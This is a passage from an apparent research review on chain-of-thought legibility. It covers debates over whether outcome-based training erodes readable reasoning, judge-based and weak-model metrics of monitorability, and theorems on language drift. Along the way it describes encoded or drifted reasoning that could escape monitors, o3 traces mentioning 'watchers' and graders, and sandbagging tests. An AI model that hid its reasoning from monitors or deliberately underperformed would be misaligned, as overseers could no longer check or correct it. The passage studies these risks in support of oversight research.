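A model can stay within human habits and still be very hard to read. One commenter pointed out that dense notes to oneself can differ greatly from explanations for other people while both remain English of a sort. Schoen strongly agreed, and thinks this is the most likely way for traces to stop being usable evidence of misbehaviour without any model trying to hide something. The spare-room argument has the same weakness. Mandelbrot's prose is intelligible to a reader with the right background, but a monitor may be a cheaper and weaker model than the one it is checking. If shorthand has a human origin, a reader has a better chance of decoding it because people's abbreviations follow familiar patterns, but it may still be undecipherable.

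The evidence is also narrow, because the measurements come from one model and one type of puzzle with its own small vocabulary. 1a3orn believes that most open-weight models would support the same argument, and read hundreds of traces from several of them without finding the unintelligible text that another researcher had reported. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* also reports failing to reproduce that researcher's results for R1. Reading many traces is a sensible check, but it isn't a measurement. V3.2's training also included a language-consistency reward and, before the final reinforcement learning, responses generated by specialised versions of the model, so its recognisably human style can't show what outcome rewards alone would have done.

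The most important limit of 1a3orn's essay is that it does not argue against slow drift, which makes language neither more nor less expressive. 1a3orn conceded this in the discussion that followed, describing drift as a separate threat, but still thinks it unlikely. 1a3orn mentioned three reasons without developing them: the way pretraining draws its examples, the expected effect of midtraining, and beliefs about how readily neural networks change. The first is the easiest to question. Pretraining draws examples at random from a fixed pool of text, in which a word's usage doesn't change, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own latest writing, so the examples can shift along with the model.

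Another commenter argued that every training update slightly changes what a model's words mean, as a side effect of learning other things. 1a3orn replied that the same happens in people, since each new thought adjusts what words mean to the person thinking it. But people keep checking their usage against everyone else's. If V3.2 had begun to use "therefore" for steps that don't follow, the change would not show up in token counts, the rate of dropped verbs, or spelling.

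## The case that training details decide the outcome

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who has read many reasoning traces from many models, doubts that outcome-based training pushes readability in any particular direction. On this view, current models can reason about equally well in clear prose or in something stranger, so which they use depends on the starting model and the messy details of the training setup, not on the pressure to get answers right. nostalgebraist holds this view tentatively and adds that there is little evidence about what makes traces more or less readable.

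1a3orn agrees with most of this and adds midtraining as another cause. Developers probably run several rounds of midtraining and reinforcement learning, using traces from one round in the next. 1a3orn therefore doubts that anyone will again build a model from natural text and outcome rewards alone. If that is right, the "default" that Schoen describes may never occur in a commercial model.

### Good starting points

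nostalgebraist suggests that some models stay readable because they could already reason readably when reinforcement learning began, which sent the training along a readable path. The exchange with Schoen doesn't spell out a mechanism, but the arithmetic of group-based training offers one.

Suppose a model writes a share *f* of its traces in an odd style and the rest in plain English, and the two styles reach the right answer with probabilities *p*_odd and *p*_plain. The Beam formula makes a behaviour's gain proportional to its frequency times its average advantage. For the odd style, that works out as

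$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot f(1-f)\,\frac{p_{\text{odd}} - p_{\text{plain}}}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If both styles work equally well, the average gain is zero and the original mix tends to persist. If the odd style works better, with 60% success against 50%, it still gains about 25 times less per batch when it appears in 1% of traces than when it appears in half of them. At 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no odd trace at all, so they can't favour it. A rare style can stay rare for a long time even if it would help. The same arithmetic protects odd habits in a model that starts out with them.

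This applies to styles the model could choose between from the beginning. It applies much less to semantic drift, in which each trace differs only slightly from the ones before and the model's normal usage shifts with them. A good start might keep a model from producing gibberish and still let "verified" lose its usual meaning.

Anthropic's Claude models seemed to offer a test. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic had said that, starting with Claude 4.5, it no longer supervised traces directly during reinforcement learning but still fine-tuned the models on earlier models' traces. If large-scale reinforcement learning always made traces unreadable unless a direct penalty prevented it, the newer models' traces should have been harder to read than their predecessors'. They weren't, and nostalgebraist suggested that the fine-tuning had kept them readable.

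It then emerged that Anthropic had accidentally sent traces to the grader in some training episodes for several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* covers similar accidents at OpenAI. Schoen thinks the news from Anthropic should shift people away from the good-starting-point hypothesis and towards pressure on the trace as the explanation. The news does remove the best example for the hypothesis. But the newer Claude models had both a readable start and some exposure to the grader, so it's unclear which of the two kept them readable.

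### One strange family among many

The main evidence for the training-details view is a comparison between developers. nostalgebraist finds that the worst reasoning traces from OpenAI's models, especially o3, are far stranger than the worst from other developers' models. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, StepFun, MiMo and Longcat all write traces much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably went through more reinforcement learning. If either capability or the amount of training determined how strange the traces are, o3 should not stand out.

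DeepSeek's R1 produced much more readable reasoning than o3 on a chemistry question from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. R1 considered in full sentences whether one carbon atom could carry both a fluorine atom and an alcohol group, while o3 mixed fragments of chemistry with lines such as "But vantage illusions parted."

nostalgebraist also asked o3 to think about a string of its own favourite odd words until it had worked out what they meant. The model tried letter counts, ciphers and synonyms. It then fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, without ever connecting its own output to the phrase it was supposed to explain. nostalgebraist took this as a hint that the words were an accident of loosely constrained training, not a glimpse of how highly capable models must reason. Schoen objected that a model's failure to explain words in a prompt doesn't show that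 it can't use them while reasoning. nostalgebraist replied that here the model was producing the words and puzzling over them within a single trace, though he admitted that he wasn't fully convinced by his own evidence.

The loops matter less now because Schoen has since traced them mostly to safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) includes traces that o3 wrote before that stage. nostalgebraist agrees that these lack the loops, but still finds them much harder to read than traces from any other developer's models, including R1-Zero. This is evidence against the erosion view, because R1-Zero was trained with a simple recipe and little attention to readability. If such training normally produced o3's style, another developer's models should have shown it by now.

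This comparison may be weak evidence. It rests on one experienced reader's impressions, and nobody outside the companies knows how much reinforcement learning most of these models received. It also covers only how strange the traces look. A trace can look much more normal than o3's and still use some words in private senses, which is the kind of change Schoen mainly predicts.

The list may also contain fewer independent cases than names. 1a3orn suspects that the GPT-5 models learned from o3's traces, and so counts them and o3 as a single piece of evidence. The same caution applies to the readable models if they learned from one another's output.

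### What each side would accept as a refutation

Nostalgebraist complained that Schoen's view can accommodate any trace, readable or not, and gave R1 as his example. Schoen had first cited a report of unreadable R1 traces to support his view. When nostalgebraist answered that R1 was usually readable, Schoen pointed out that DeepSeek had trained it to be. Nostalgebraist argued that if the evidence really is that messy, both sides should admit they have very little of it and stop arguing over particular models.

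Schoen answered that his two statements about R1 were compatible, because DeepSeek's countermeasures had made R1 more readable than R1-Zero but not fully readable. He was claiming only the direction of the effect, not its size. He added that models such as Gemini and Grok were no evidence either way, since nobody in the discussion knew how they had been trained, and that nostalgebraist had been wrong to count them as evidence in favour of good starting points.

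Schoen has the stronger argument about R1-Zero, because its training is unusually well documented and the result went in the direction he predicts. nostalgebraist replies that R1-Zero is still much easier to read than o3, but that is a point about the size of the effect.

The claim of "no evidence either way" is harder to defend for a whole group of models. Suppose, as a simple version of the erosion view, that traces stay readable if and only if the developer puts pressure on them. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all nine families on nostalgebraist's list are readable is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. At 50%, it is about 0.2%. The nine readable families therefore count against this version unless pressure on traces is very common, which it may well be, given the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence is also weaker if the families share data or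 methods, because there are then fewer than nine independent cases.

Countermeasures also don't always work. When OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on reasoning traces during safety training, the traces became harder to read, which surprised both nostalgebraist and Schoen. nostalgebraist concluded that Schoen shouldn't be so sure whether Anthropic's accidental grading had made traces more or less readable. Schoen objected that training a model to imitate example traces need not have the same effect as rewarding it for how its traces look. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes an unseen countermeasure a weaker explanation for a readable trace, because anyone who proposes one has to say what kind of pressure it applied and why that kind should help.

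Schoen made a similar complaint about his critics, asking 1a3orn what evidence would show that the sceptics were wrong. He compared explaining each strange model by its own training fault to adding epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to patch their models of the planets. He argued that such explanations could not have predicted the foreign scripts in GPT-5.3-Codex's traces.

nostalgebraist said that those scripts were what he would have expected from OpenAI, though he acknowledged that he was saying so after the fact. He thinks the company's models overlearn verbal habits and use them indiscriminately, in their answers as well as their traces. One chat version of GPT-5.2 kept announcing how it would handle a tense conversation, often in a heading, with phrases like "I want to say this gently (but firmly)". People read those answers, so the lack of an outside reader can't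 explain the habit. It does fit the idea that something about OpenAI's training produces verbal tics, but a stock phrase in an answer is a long way from o3's reasoning, and the two may have different causes.

### The quarrel over open-weight models

Anyone can download and run open-weight models and read their full traces, which should make their readability easier to debate. In a 2025 paper, Jozdien reported unreadable traces from several of these models, including R1 and the Qwen model QwQ. Schoen cited the paper as evidence that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

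nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and didn't recognise the description. Jozdien had reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies. A badly configured host can make R1 lapse into what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words that resembles random picks from the vocabulary. It can appear in the final answer as well as the trace, which suggests a fault in running the model rather than a way of reasoning. Jozdien replied that, as he remembered it, the hosts with readable traces were the ones marked as serving quantized copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely. On that account, the readable copies were the damaged ones.

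nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's code using Novita as the host instead of Targon, and reported the result in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* in April 2026. The model attempted 100 GPQA questions three times each, with the answer options removed, and GPT-4o judged the readability of its reasoning. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts served the model at the same reduced precision.

The traces from Novita were far more readable. Their average illegibility score was about 2.3, and none scored above 5; nostalgebraist counted scores of 7 or more as highly illegible. The judge rated even the three traces that scored 5 as moderately legible. R1 also gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones through Novita, especially on the questions where the original traces had been hardest to read.

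The accuracy result makes this persuasive. If Novita had been serving a damaged copy that happened to write more plainly, its answers should have been worse. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service, so there was no official version to compare against, but a host that produces both clearer traces and better answers is probably serving a version closer to the model DeepSeek trained.

Jozdien found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and that the judge had sometimes given high illegibility scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He still thought the Qwen results probably depended less on the host, though he wasn't confident, and he pointed out that unreadable text could be somewhat useful to a model even if plainer text would work better. He also thought other evidence supported Schoen's claims fairly well.

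*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar difficulty reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models and describes the limits of using a language model as the judge. In a separate comment, its author said that different judges gave inconsistent scores and that Chinese words might raise a trace's score even when they made sense in context.

This removes one of the few pieces of evidence for unreadable traces from outside OpenAI, but it adds little support for the training-details view. Schoen would also expect R1's traces to be readable, because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on corrected, readable reasoning. R1-Zero is the more relevant model, but nostalgebraist did not rerun it. He had argued earlier that DeepSeek's countermeasures might not have done much, because R1-Zero was only slightly less readable than R1 on Jozdien's numbers. That argument no longer holds, because it relied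 on the R1 number, which he already doubted at the time and which his rerun later contradicted.

### How the training-details view could fail

Any single model can be explained after the fact by attributing readable reasoning to a good starting point and strange reasoning to a bad training setup. But nostalgebraist, who holds this view, has made some forecasts. He would be surprised if the gap in readability between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ever closed, or if Claude ever became as hard to read as o3. The first forecast is a poor test because OpenAI could close the gap by changing its training, which would be consistent with the view. The second is a better test because if Claude started out readable and Anthropic kept its setup much the same, but Claude's reasoning became as strange as o3's after more outcome-based training, the good starting point would not have kept it readable.

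A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take several copies of one base model, fine-tune each to reason in a different style, and then give them all the same long outcome-based training with no pressure on their traces. If training details decide the outcome, the models should end up differing clearly in readability. If they all became hard to read, the starting point would only have delayed the erosion that Schoen expects. The pretraining view would look stronger if they all returned to plain English, including those fine-tuned to reason in odd styles.

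The claim that pressure to perform does not determine whether reasoning stays readable could also be wrong independently of the rest of the case. If keeping traces readable greatly reduced accuracy across many models and tasks, rather than slightly reducing it on coding as in DeepSeek's small model, that pressure would favour unreadable reasoning. nostalgebraist limits his claim to current levels of capability, so a large loss of accuracy in much stronger models would show where the claim stops applying, not that it was wrong about the models whose traces he had read.

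## What counts as unreadable, and how readability is measured

The dispute over R1's traces was partly about what "illegible" means, which depends on the reader. A chemist can follow a trace full of reaction shorthand that almost no one else can read, and a monitor who knows only English can't read a trace in Chinese. A useful definition has to distinguish notation that a particular reader hasn't learned from text that only the model can read.

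### Unfamiliar notation and unreadable text

Three tests help distinguish readable reasoning from unreadable reasoning: whether a competent reader of the notation can follow it, whether someone can translate it into plain language without losing anything, and whether its words and symbols keep the same meaning throughout.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a borderline case, a model fine-tuned to reason in ROT-13 while preserving the quality of its output. ROT-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so "The" becomes "Gur". The trace is in an unfamiliar notation that looks like gibberish, but anyone who knows the rule can recover every word.

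The tests are easier to compare on a small problem. A tap adds 8 litres a minute to an empty 120-litre tank, which leaks 3 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to fill? The four possible traces below all reach the right answer, 24 minutes.

| Style | Trace |
|---|---|
| Full English | The tank gains 8 litres a minute and loses 3, so it fills at 5 litres a minute. 120 ÷ 5 = 24 minutes. Check: 24 × 5 = 120. |
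| Code | `net = 8 - 3; t = 120 / net; assert t * net == 120; print(t)` |
| English and Chinese | 净流入 is 8 − 3 = 5 litres a minute, 所以 120 ÷ 5 = 24 minutes. 验算: 24 × 5 = 120. |
| Drifted wording | The leak is 5 litres a minute, so the tank takes 120 ÷ 5 = 24 minutes. Verified. |

The English trace passes all three tests. The code also passes them for a reader who knows that `assert` stops the program if a condition is false. In the mixed trace, the Chinese means "net inflow", "so" and "checking the calculation", and a bilingual reader loses none of the meaning.

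Suppose that in the drifted trace "leak" has come to mean the net rate at which the tank fills, and "verified" means only that the model is moving on. A translator would turn the trace into a false statement that the tank loses 5 litres a minute, followed by a false report of a check. The trace still seems to pass the first test, because any English speaker can read the words and the arithmetic is right. An attentive reader might notice the change in "leak", because the problem used the word for the 3 litres, but nothing in the trace shows that "verified" has changed. The test for stable meaning therefore has to cover many traces from different stages of training, so that a researcher can see whether a check still comes before "verified".

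### Scores from a model judge

Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to grade them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) provides a full set of instructions for such a judge. The judge scores each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility (readability) and coverage. Legibility measures whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the trace unaided and in the same language. Coverage measures whether that person could reach the model's answer from the trace without adding any significant steps.

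The instructions include worked examples about a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A complete German solution to an English question gets 0 for readability and 4 for coverage. A trace with only the statement that the model must compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for readability and 2 for coverage. A trace about clouds shaped like the numbers and a bird singing about 5 gets 2 for both.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade only hard problems that the model solved. On an easy problem, the trace may be an explanation added after the model has settled on an answer. On a problem the model fails, a confused trace may reflect weak ability rather than unreadable reasoning. Leaving out failures reduces the effect of weak ability on the score, but it also excludes any trace in which odd wording led the model to a wrong answer.

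To test the judge, the team damaged good traces. They encoded some in ROT-13 or Base64, rewrote others in a fictional language, and replaced words with nonsense that kept the grammar. Readability scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing steps lowered coverage, often without affecting readability. But none of these changes gradually gave a familiar word a new meaning, so the tests don't show whether the judge would notice semantic drift.

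Emmons and colleagues then graded five models. Average readability ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. They considered most of the differences negligible. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Qwen3's readability fell by 3.7 points to 93.6%, a larger change than the 2.6-point range across all five models under the original judge. The scores are good evidence that these models' traces were not gibberish, but they are too sensitive to the choice of judge to support conclusions about small differences between models.

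The scale also gives a mix of languages a 2, so the mixed tank trace would score about 2, while the drifted one could score 4. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. That is reasonable for an alarm, but the rule can rank a trace that a bilingual reader understands below one that misleads everybody.

*CLORE* (2026) instead averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a response that is "illegible or task-irrelevant". Averaging reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but the score still combines illegibility with irrelevance. A clear digression about the history of plumbing would count against the tank trace in the same way as corrupted text. Scores from different judges may therefore disagree because they measure different things.

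### Why a model may read what people cannot

Large models learn many languages, programming notations and common ciphers from their training text. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) uses this in a prompt that instructs a model to compress text for another model by switching freely between human languages and replacing connecting words with emoji and logical symbols. Sullivan and Koller cite 2026 work in which prompting made text illegible to people with little loss for the models that read it.

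A judge can also solve the problem itself and fill in whatever the trace leaves out. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the steps a trace can skip while still getting full marks for coverage depend partly on the judge's ability. They tell the judge to imagine an ordinary person reading without help, and the low scores for ROT-13 suggest that this works when the text is obviously encoded. Dense shorthand is harder to score, because a judge that reads it easily has no clear sign of where a person would get lost.

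If the monitor is a model, the trace may only need to be readable to a model. People would then have to trust the monitor's account of a text they couldn't check themselves.

### Using weaker models as readers

Another approach is to see whether a reader can do something with the trace, instead of asking for an opinion about it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's trace and asked them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer openings. The main score for a strong model *T* is

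$$\text{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu_T(x)$$

where μ_T(*x*) is the weak models' average accuracy after reading the first *x*% of each trace, and *X* is the set of percentages tested. FOTU stands for first-order transfer utility. With cuts at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a trace that lets a weak model succeed from the halfway point onwards scores 0.75. One that helps only when complete scores 0.25, even if every sentence in it is clear.

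The team tested 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. More accurate models tended to score lower on transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third.

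A trace could score high because it is longer and may contain more help, or because it states its answer early and the weak model can copy it. Length had a correlation of 0.68 with score, but after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. Using only the parts of traces before the answer appeared also gave a similar ranking, with an average correlation of 0.84.

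They also calculated a second score, intended to show whether a trace reveals information steadily. They recorded the point in each trace at which the weak model first succeeds, then measured how widely those points are spread. Because this measures spread across traces rather than within each one, a model that revealed everything in one step could still score well if that step came at different points in different traces.

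Higher transfer utility doesn't always mean that traces are easier to monitor. On mathematics, weak monitors checked traces more accurately when they came from models with higher transfer utility. For one monitor and one set of deliberately inserted errors, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 with precision, the share of flagged traces that were really wrong. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the team adjusted for length. The team suggests that small models lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning. A low score can therefore reflect the monitor's lack of knowledge even when the trace is readable. The team did not test human readers.

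Sullivan and Koller test whether three small models can guess the original model's answer, correct or not, from its reasoning trace. They cut each trace at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, and withhold the question so that the small models can't simply solve the problem themselves. By this measure, two of the three models that Sullivan and Koller trained on outcome rewards wrote less readable traces than copies fine-tuned on worked examples.

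Withholding the question also makes some clear traces look bad. "Net 5, so 24" is nearly meaningless to someone who hasn't read about the tank, though it is easy to follow for someone who has. Sullivan and Koller use the three readers to stand in for human language, but admit that all three have probably drifted from it. Averaging helps if the readers drifted in different directions, but it can't remove a bias they share. In a variation, the readers are other copies trained in the same way as the writer. If they read the writer's trace better than copies trained by another method read each other's traces, they have probably drifted in the same direction as the writer.

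In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test whether a reasoning trace is sufficient on its own. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then have a strong model guess the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. If the two guesses agree, the trace counts as sufficient. They call this measure permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

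These tests would probably miss the drifted tank trace, because its calculation leads to 24 no matter what "leak" and "verified" mean. A test based on answers can detect drift only when misreading a word leads the reader to a different answer.

### Counting words

Surface counts are easy to compute, and anyone can repeat them. The simplest is the share of a trace written in a non-Latin script. It would flag the mixed tank trace but miss gibberish written in English. Depending on the setup, it might also count Greek letters in an equation.

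Word frequency is more informative. For any word *w*, the ratio is

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{share of words in the traces that are } w}{\text{share of words in ordinary text that are } w}$$

A word that appears once per 10,000 words in the traces and once per 10 million words in ordinary text has a ratio of 1,000. 1a3orn cites a ratio above 8,000 for "marinade" in o3's traces on science questions. Subject matter is unlikely to explain a ratio that high, but it can explain smaller ones. Traces about tanks will use "litres" far more than the average web page does, so a fair comparison needs human text on similar problems. The ratio also doesn't show what a word means in the traces.

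*The Unintelligibility is Ours* tracked increasingly clipped writing by measuring the share of words that are forms of "to be". A low share is a rough sign of compression, but it can easily be wrong. Neither a page of equations nor the code for the tank problem contains "is", yet both keep all of their reasoning.

1a3orn has suggested a test for whether odd words form a working language. In human languages, a word's frequency falls in a regular way with its rank, roughly as

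$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{(r+b)^a}$$

where *r* is the word's rank by frequency and *a* and *b* are constants. If a model's unusual tokens carried its thinking, their frequencies should follow a similar curve. Meaningless filler would have no particular reason to. The test is better suited to an entirely new language than to drift, because English words with altered meanings could keep the frequencies they had before.

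Researchers can also remove the odd words and see whether the model performs worse. 1a3orn would expect a large drop if the words form a more efficient language, and little or none if they are useless leftovers. A moderate drop could mean a block of filler helps the model move on when it is stuck. The result is hard to interpret, though, because removing words also leaves the model with text unlike its usual writing, which could lower its performance even if the words did nothing.

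### Probability under a reference model

A reference language model can measure how surprising a trace is. The usual score is perplexity. For a trace of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{\text{ref}}(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p*_ref is the probability that the reference model gave each token. A perplexity of 4 means that the reference model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

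Unreadable text often has high perplexity, but so does text that contains an original idea or a rare technical term. A reasoning trace that degenerates into a loop can have very low perplexity, because a language model assigns a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared ten times in a row.

Perplexity can also fall during outcome-based training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that such training made models increasingly produce responses that were likely under the base model. This supports the pretraining view for wording, but it doesn't show that meanings stayed the same. "Verified" could be a likely word after a calculation even if the trained model no longer used it to mean that it had checked the result.

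Perplexity measures how plausible the model's writing is as ordinary text. Sullivan and Koller's definition of language drift instead measures how much probability the model still assigns to what people write. If a model wrote only in short, plain sentences, its traces could have low perplexity and might be the easiest of all to read. The model could still count as having drifted a long way, because it would assign very little probability to most other human writing.

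### Which changes the measures can detect

The measures are much better at finding strange-looking text than at finding familiar words with new meanings.

| Measure | Compression | Semantic drift | Degenerate repetition | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's readability score | If it confuses the judge | Rarely | Yes | Unless the judge can decode it |
| Judge's coverage score | If steps are missing | Rarely | If loops replace steps | Unless the judge can decode it |
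| Weak model finishes the problem | If steps are missing | If it changes the answer | If loops confuse the reader | Yes |
| Guess without the question | If too little context remains | If it changes the guess | If loops confuse the reader | Yes |
| Share of non-Latin script | No | No | No | If it uses such a script |
| Word frequency | If small words disappear | If frequency changes too | Yes | Yes |
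| Density of "to be" | Roughly | No | Unreliably | Can't tell it from compression |
| Perplexity | Often | Rarely | As unusually low values | As high values |

Finding semantic drift requires tracking what words refer to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, did this for "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in o3's traces. They recorded how often each word referred to something outside the scenario the model had been given, such as a grader, and compared the results across successive stages of training. Words like "disclaim" and "illusions" stood out in degenerate passages, but finding "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" took extensive manual review. Those three words became more common during training, which a frequency count could have picked up. A word whose meaning changed while its frequency stayed the same would be harder to find.

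Comparing a word's use across stages of training gives stronger evidence of drift than any single quotation, but someone still has to judge what the word ordinarily means and what each use refers to. For example, two readers of 1a3orn's essay thought "watchers" was a natural choice. One read it as religious language, and the other took it to mean that somebody might be reading.

### Readable traces that are incomplete or untrue

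A trace can score well on every measure of readability and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model had seen the tank problem during training and memorized the answer. The full English trace would be readable and its coverage would be complete, but it would not be faithful, because the model would have recalled 24 instead of working it out through the steps shown.

Faithfulness is very hard to measure, since nobody can fully interpret a network's internal computation. It may also be more than a monitor needs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can supply that fact can still follow it. Monitorability depends on whether the trace contains the information needed to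 predict the behaviour and whether the monitor can understand it.

Coverage doesn't require a trace to be consistent either. In another of the triangle examples from Emmons and colleagues, the model correctly derives 5 in its trace, then rejects that result and calculates 2.92 using an invented "Newton's law of triangles". The final answer is still 5, and the reasoning needed to reach it is in the trace where a monitor can find it, so the trace gets full marks for both readability and coverage.

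Readable steps can also look more important than they are. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined a geometry trace in which the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake. They had the model continue many times from before and after each step, and counted how often it reached its original answer. One expression of doubt made no difference to that rate, while the other, which uncovered a sign error in a point's position, raised it from about 52% to 94%. A person reading the two sentences would have had little reason to expect such different effects.

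Model judges also had trouble picking out the steps that mattered. In tests by Du and colleagues, capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noisy measurements allowed. A judge fine-tuned for the task did much better on traces that ended in wrong answers, but still struggled with those that ended in right ones. Yu and colleagues describe two ways in which a trace's readability may not match how much the model relies on it. A model may write detailed steps that anyone could check and then ignore them, or it may depend heavily on a trace too vague to check.

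Researchers can test monitorability directly by giving a monitor the traces and seeing whether it detects a known behaviour. OpenAI's main score, g-mean2, combines how often the monitor catches the behaviour with how often it correctly clears cases without it. In some tests, the researchers give the model a reason to misbehave and compare its behaviour with and without that reason. If the reason has no real effect, chance differences can still look like misbehaviour, and the monitor gets a lower score for missing misbehaviour that didn't occur.

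Guan and colleagues found that a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, had counted many ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging. This made monitorability seem to fall late in a long reinforcement learning run. They now use 60% of the samples for each problem to decide whether the incentive to sandbag had a real effect, and the rest to calculate the score. With that change, too few valid cases remained after about step 600 to report a score.

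## Whether outcome rewards force language to drift: proofs and a controlled experiment

Measuring the traces of a finished model can't show what made them odd. Sullivan and Koller try to establish the cause in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, published in October 2026. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is outcome-based training on answers that a program can check. The paper presents three theorems and an experiment in which the researchers trained the same small models on outcome rewards and on worked examples. It concludes that outcome rewards permit unlimited drift, that unfamiliar tasks cause it, and that developers can't prevent it without losing performance. The proofs are valid, but they show less about readability than those conclusions suggest, because of how the theorems define drift.

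### Drift as distance from human language

Let *P* be the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a prompt *x*, and let π be the model's distribution. In symbols, Sullivan and Koller's measure of language drift is

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

averaged over the prompts people write. Nobody can compute *P*, so the theorems treat it as fixed but unknown. Drift is large when the model almost never writes something that people often write.

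Suppose people solve an equation by factoring half the time and by completing the square the other half, and both derivations are easy to read. If a model factors 99% of the time and completes the square 1% of the time, its drift is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.6$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the model completes the square only once in a million attempts, its drift is about 6.2. Yet everything it writes is a standard derivation that any reader of the human versions could follow.

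Conversely, drift can be small even when much of the text is unreadable, so drift in this sense doesn't reliably measure readability. A model that copies human traces half the time and writes gibberish the other half has a drift of ln 2, or about 0.69. If nine traces in ten are gibberish, the drift is 2.3, still well below the 6.2 of the model that nearly always factors, whose text is readable.

### Unlimited drift under outcome rewards

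Sullivan and Koller define an outcome-based training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. The definition doesn't involve gradients or learning rates, so a run can consist of a single change from one model to a completely different one. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a nonzero probability in human language and in every model.

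They then prove that, from any starting model, some run has drift greater than any number one cares to name. For each prompt, they take the trace that people are least likely to write and pair it with the best answer. Let π* be a policy that always produces this pair, and let π₀ be the starting model. They mix the two:

$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)\pi^*$$

As *n* grows, the reward never drops below its starting value, and the probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero. People still write those other traces, so the drift grows without limit.

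The proof uses the least human trace, but every step also works with the trace people are most likely to write, because the drift comes from all the traces the model has abandoned. A model that answered each question with the single most typical human derivation would also drift without limit. The theorem confirms that the reward alone won't stop a model from becoming unreadable, but it applies equally to a model that becomes monotonous.

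For supervised fine-tuning, Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has a finite ceiling. The training examples come from a fixed distribution at a fixed distance from human language, and a run that never fits the examples worse than it did at the start can move only a limited distance from them. But the ceiling can be very high: if some text is a million times as likely in human language as in the training data, the bound in the proof is at least about a million nats. A finite ceiling also doesn't guarantee readable traces, since a company could fine-tune a model on traces in a cipher and still satisfy the theorem. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run could drift further than an outcome-based run on the same task. Their theorems compare only the greatest drift that each method allows.

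### Whether limiting drift costs accuracy

The most worrying theorem concerns performance. For any cap ε on drift, there is a looser cap δ that allows a higher expected reward *R*:

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi) \le \delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\text{LD}(\pi) \le \epsilon} R(\pi)$$

The policy that maximises reward always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this policy assigns zero probability to some of what people write, which makes its drift infinite. Any model with finite drift still gives a wrong answer occasionally, so it could get more reward by moving slightly closer to the reward-maximising policy. Sullivan and Koller infer that developers can't both prevent drift and maximise reward, and suggest that this may explain why DeepSeek's language-consistency reward hurt performance.

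How much this matters depends on how much reward a given amount of drift buys. Suppose 10% of human solutions to a problem are wrong. A model copies the human solutions word for word, correct and incorrect, but produces the incorrect ones less often. When its error rate is *e*, its drift is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{1-e} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{e}$$

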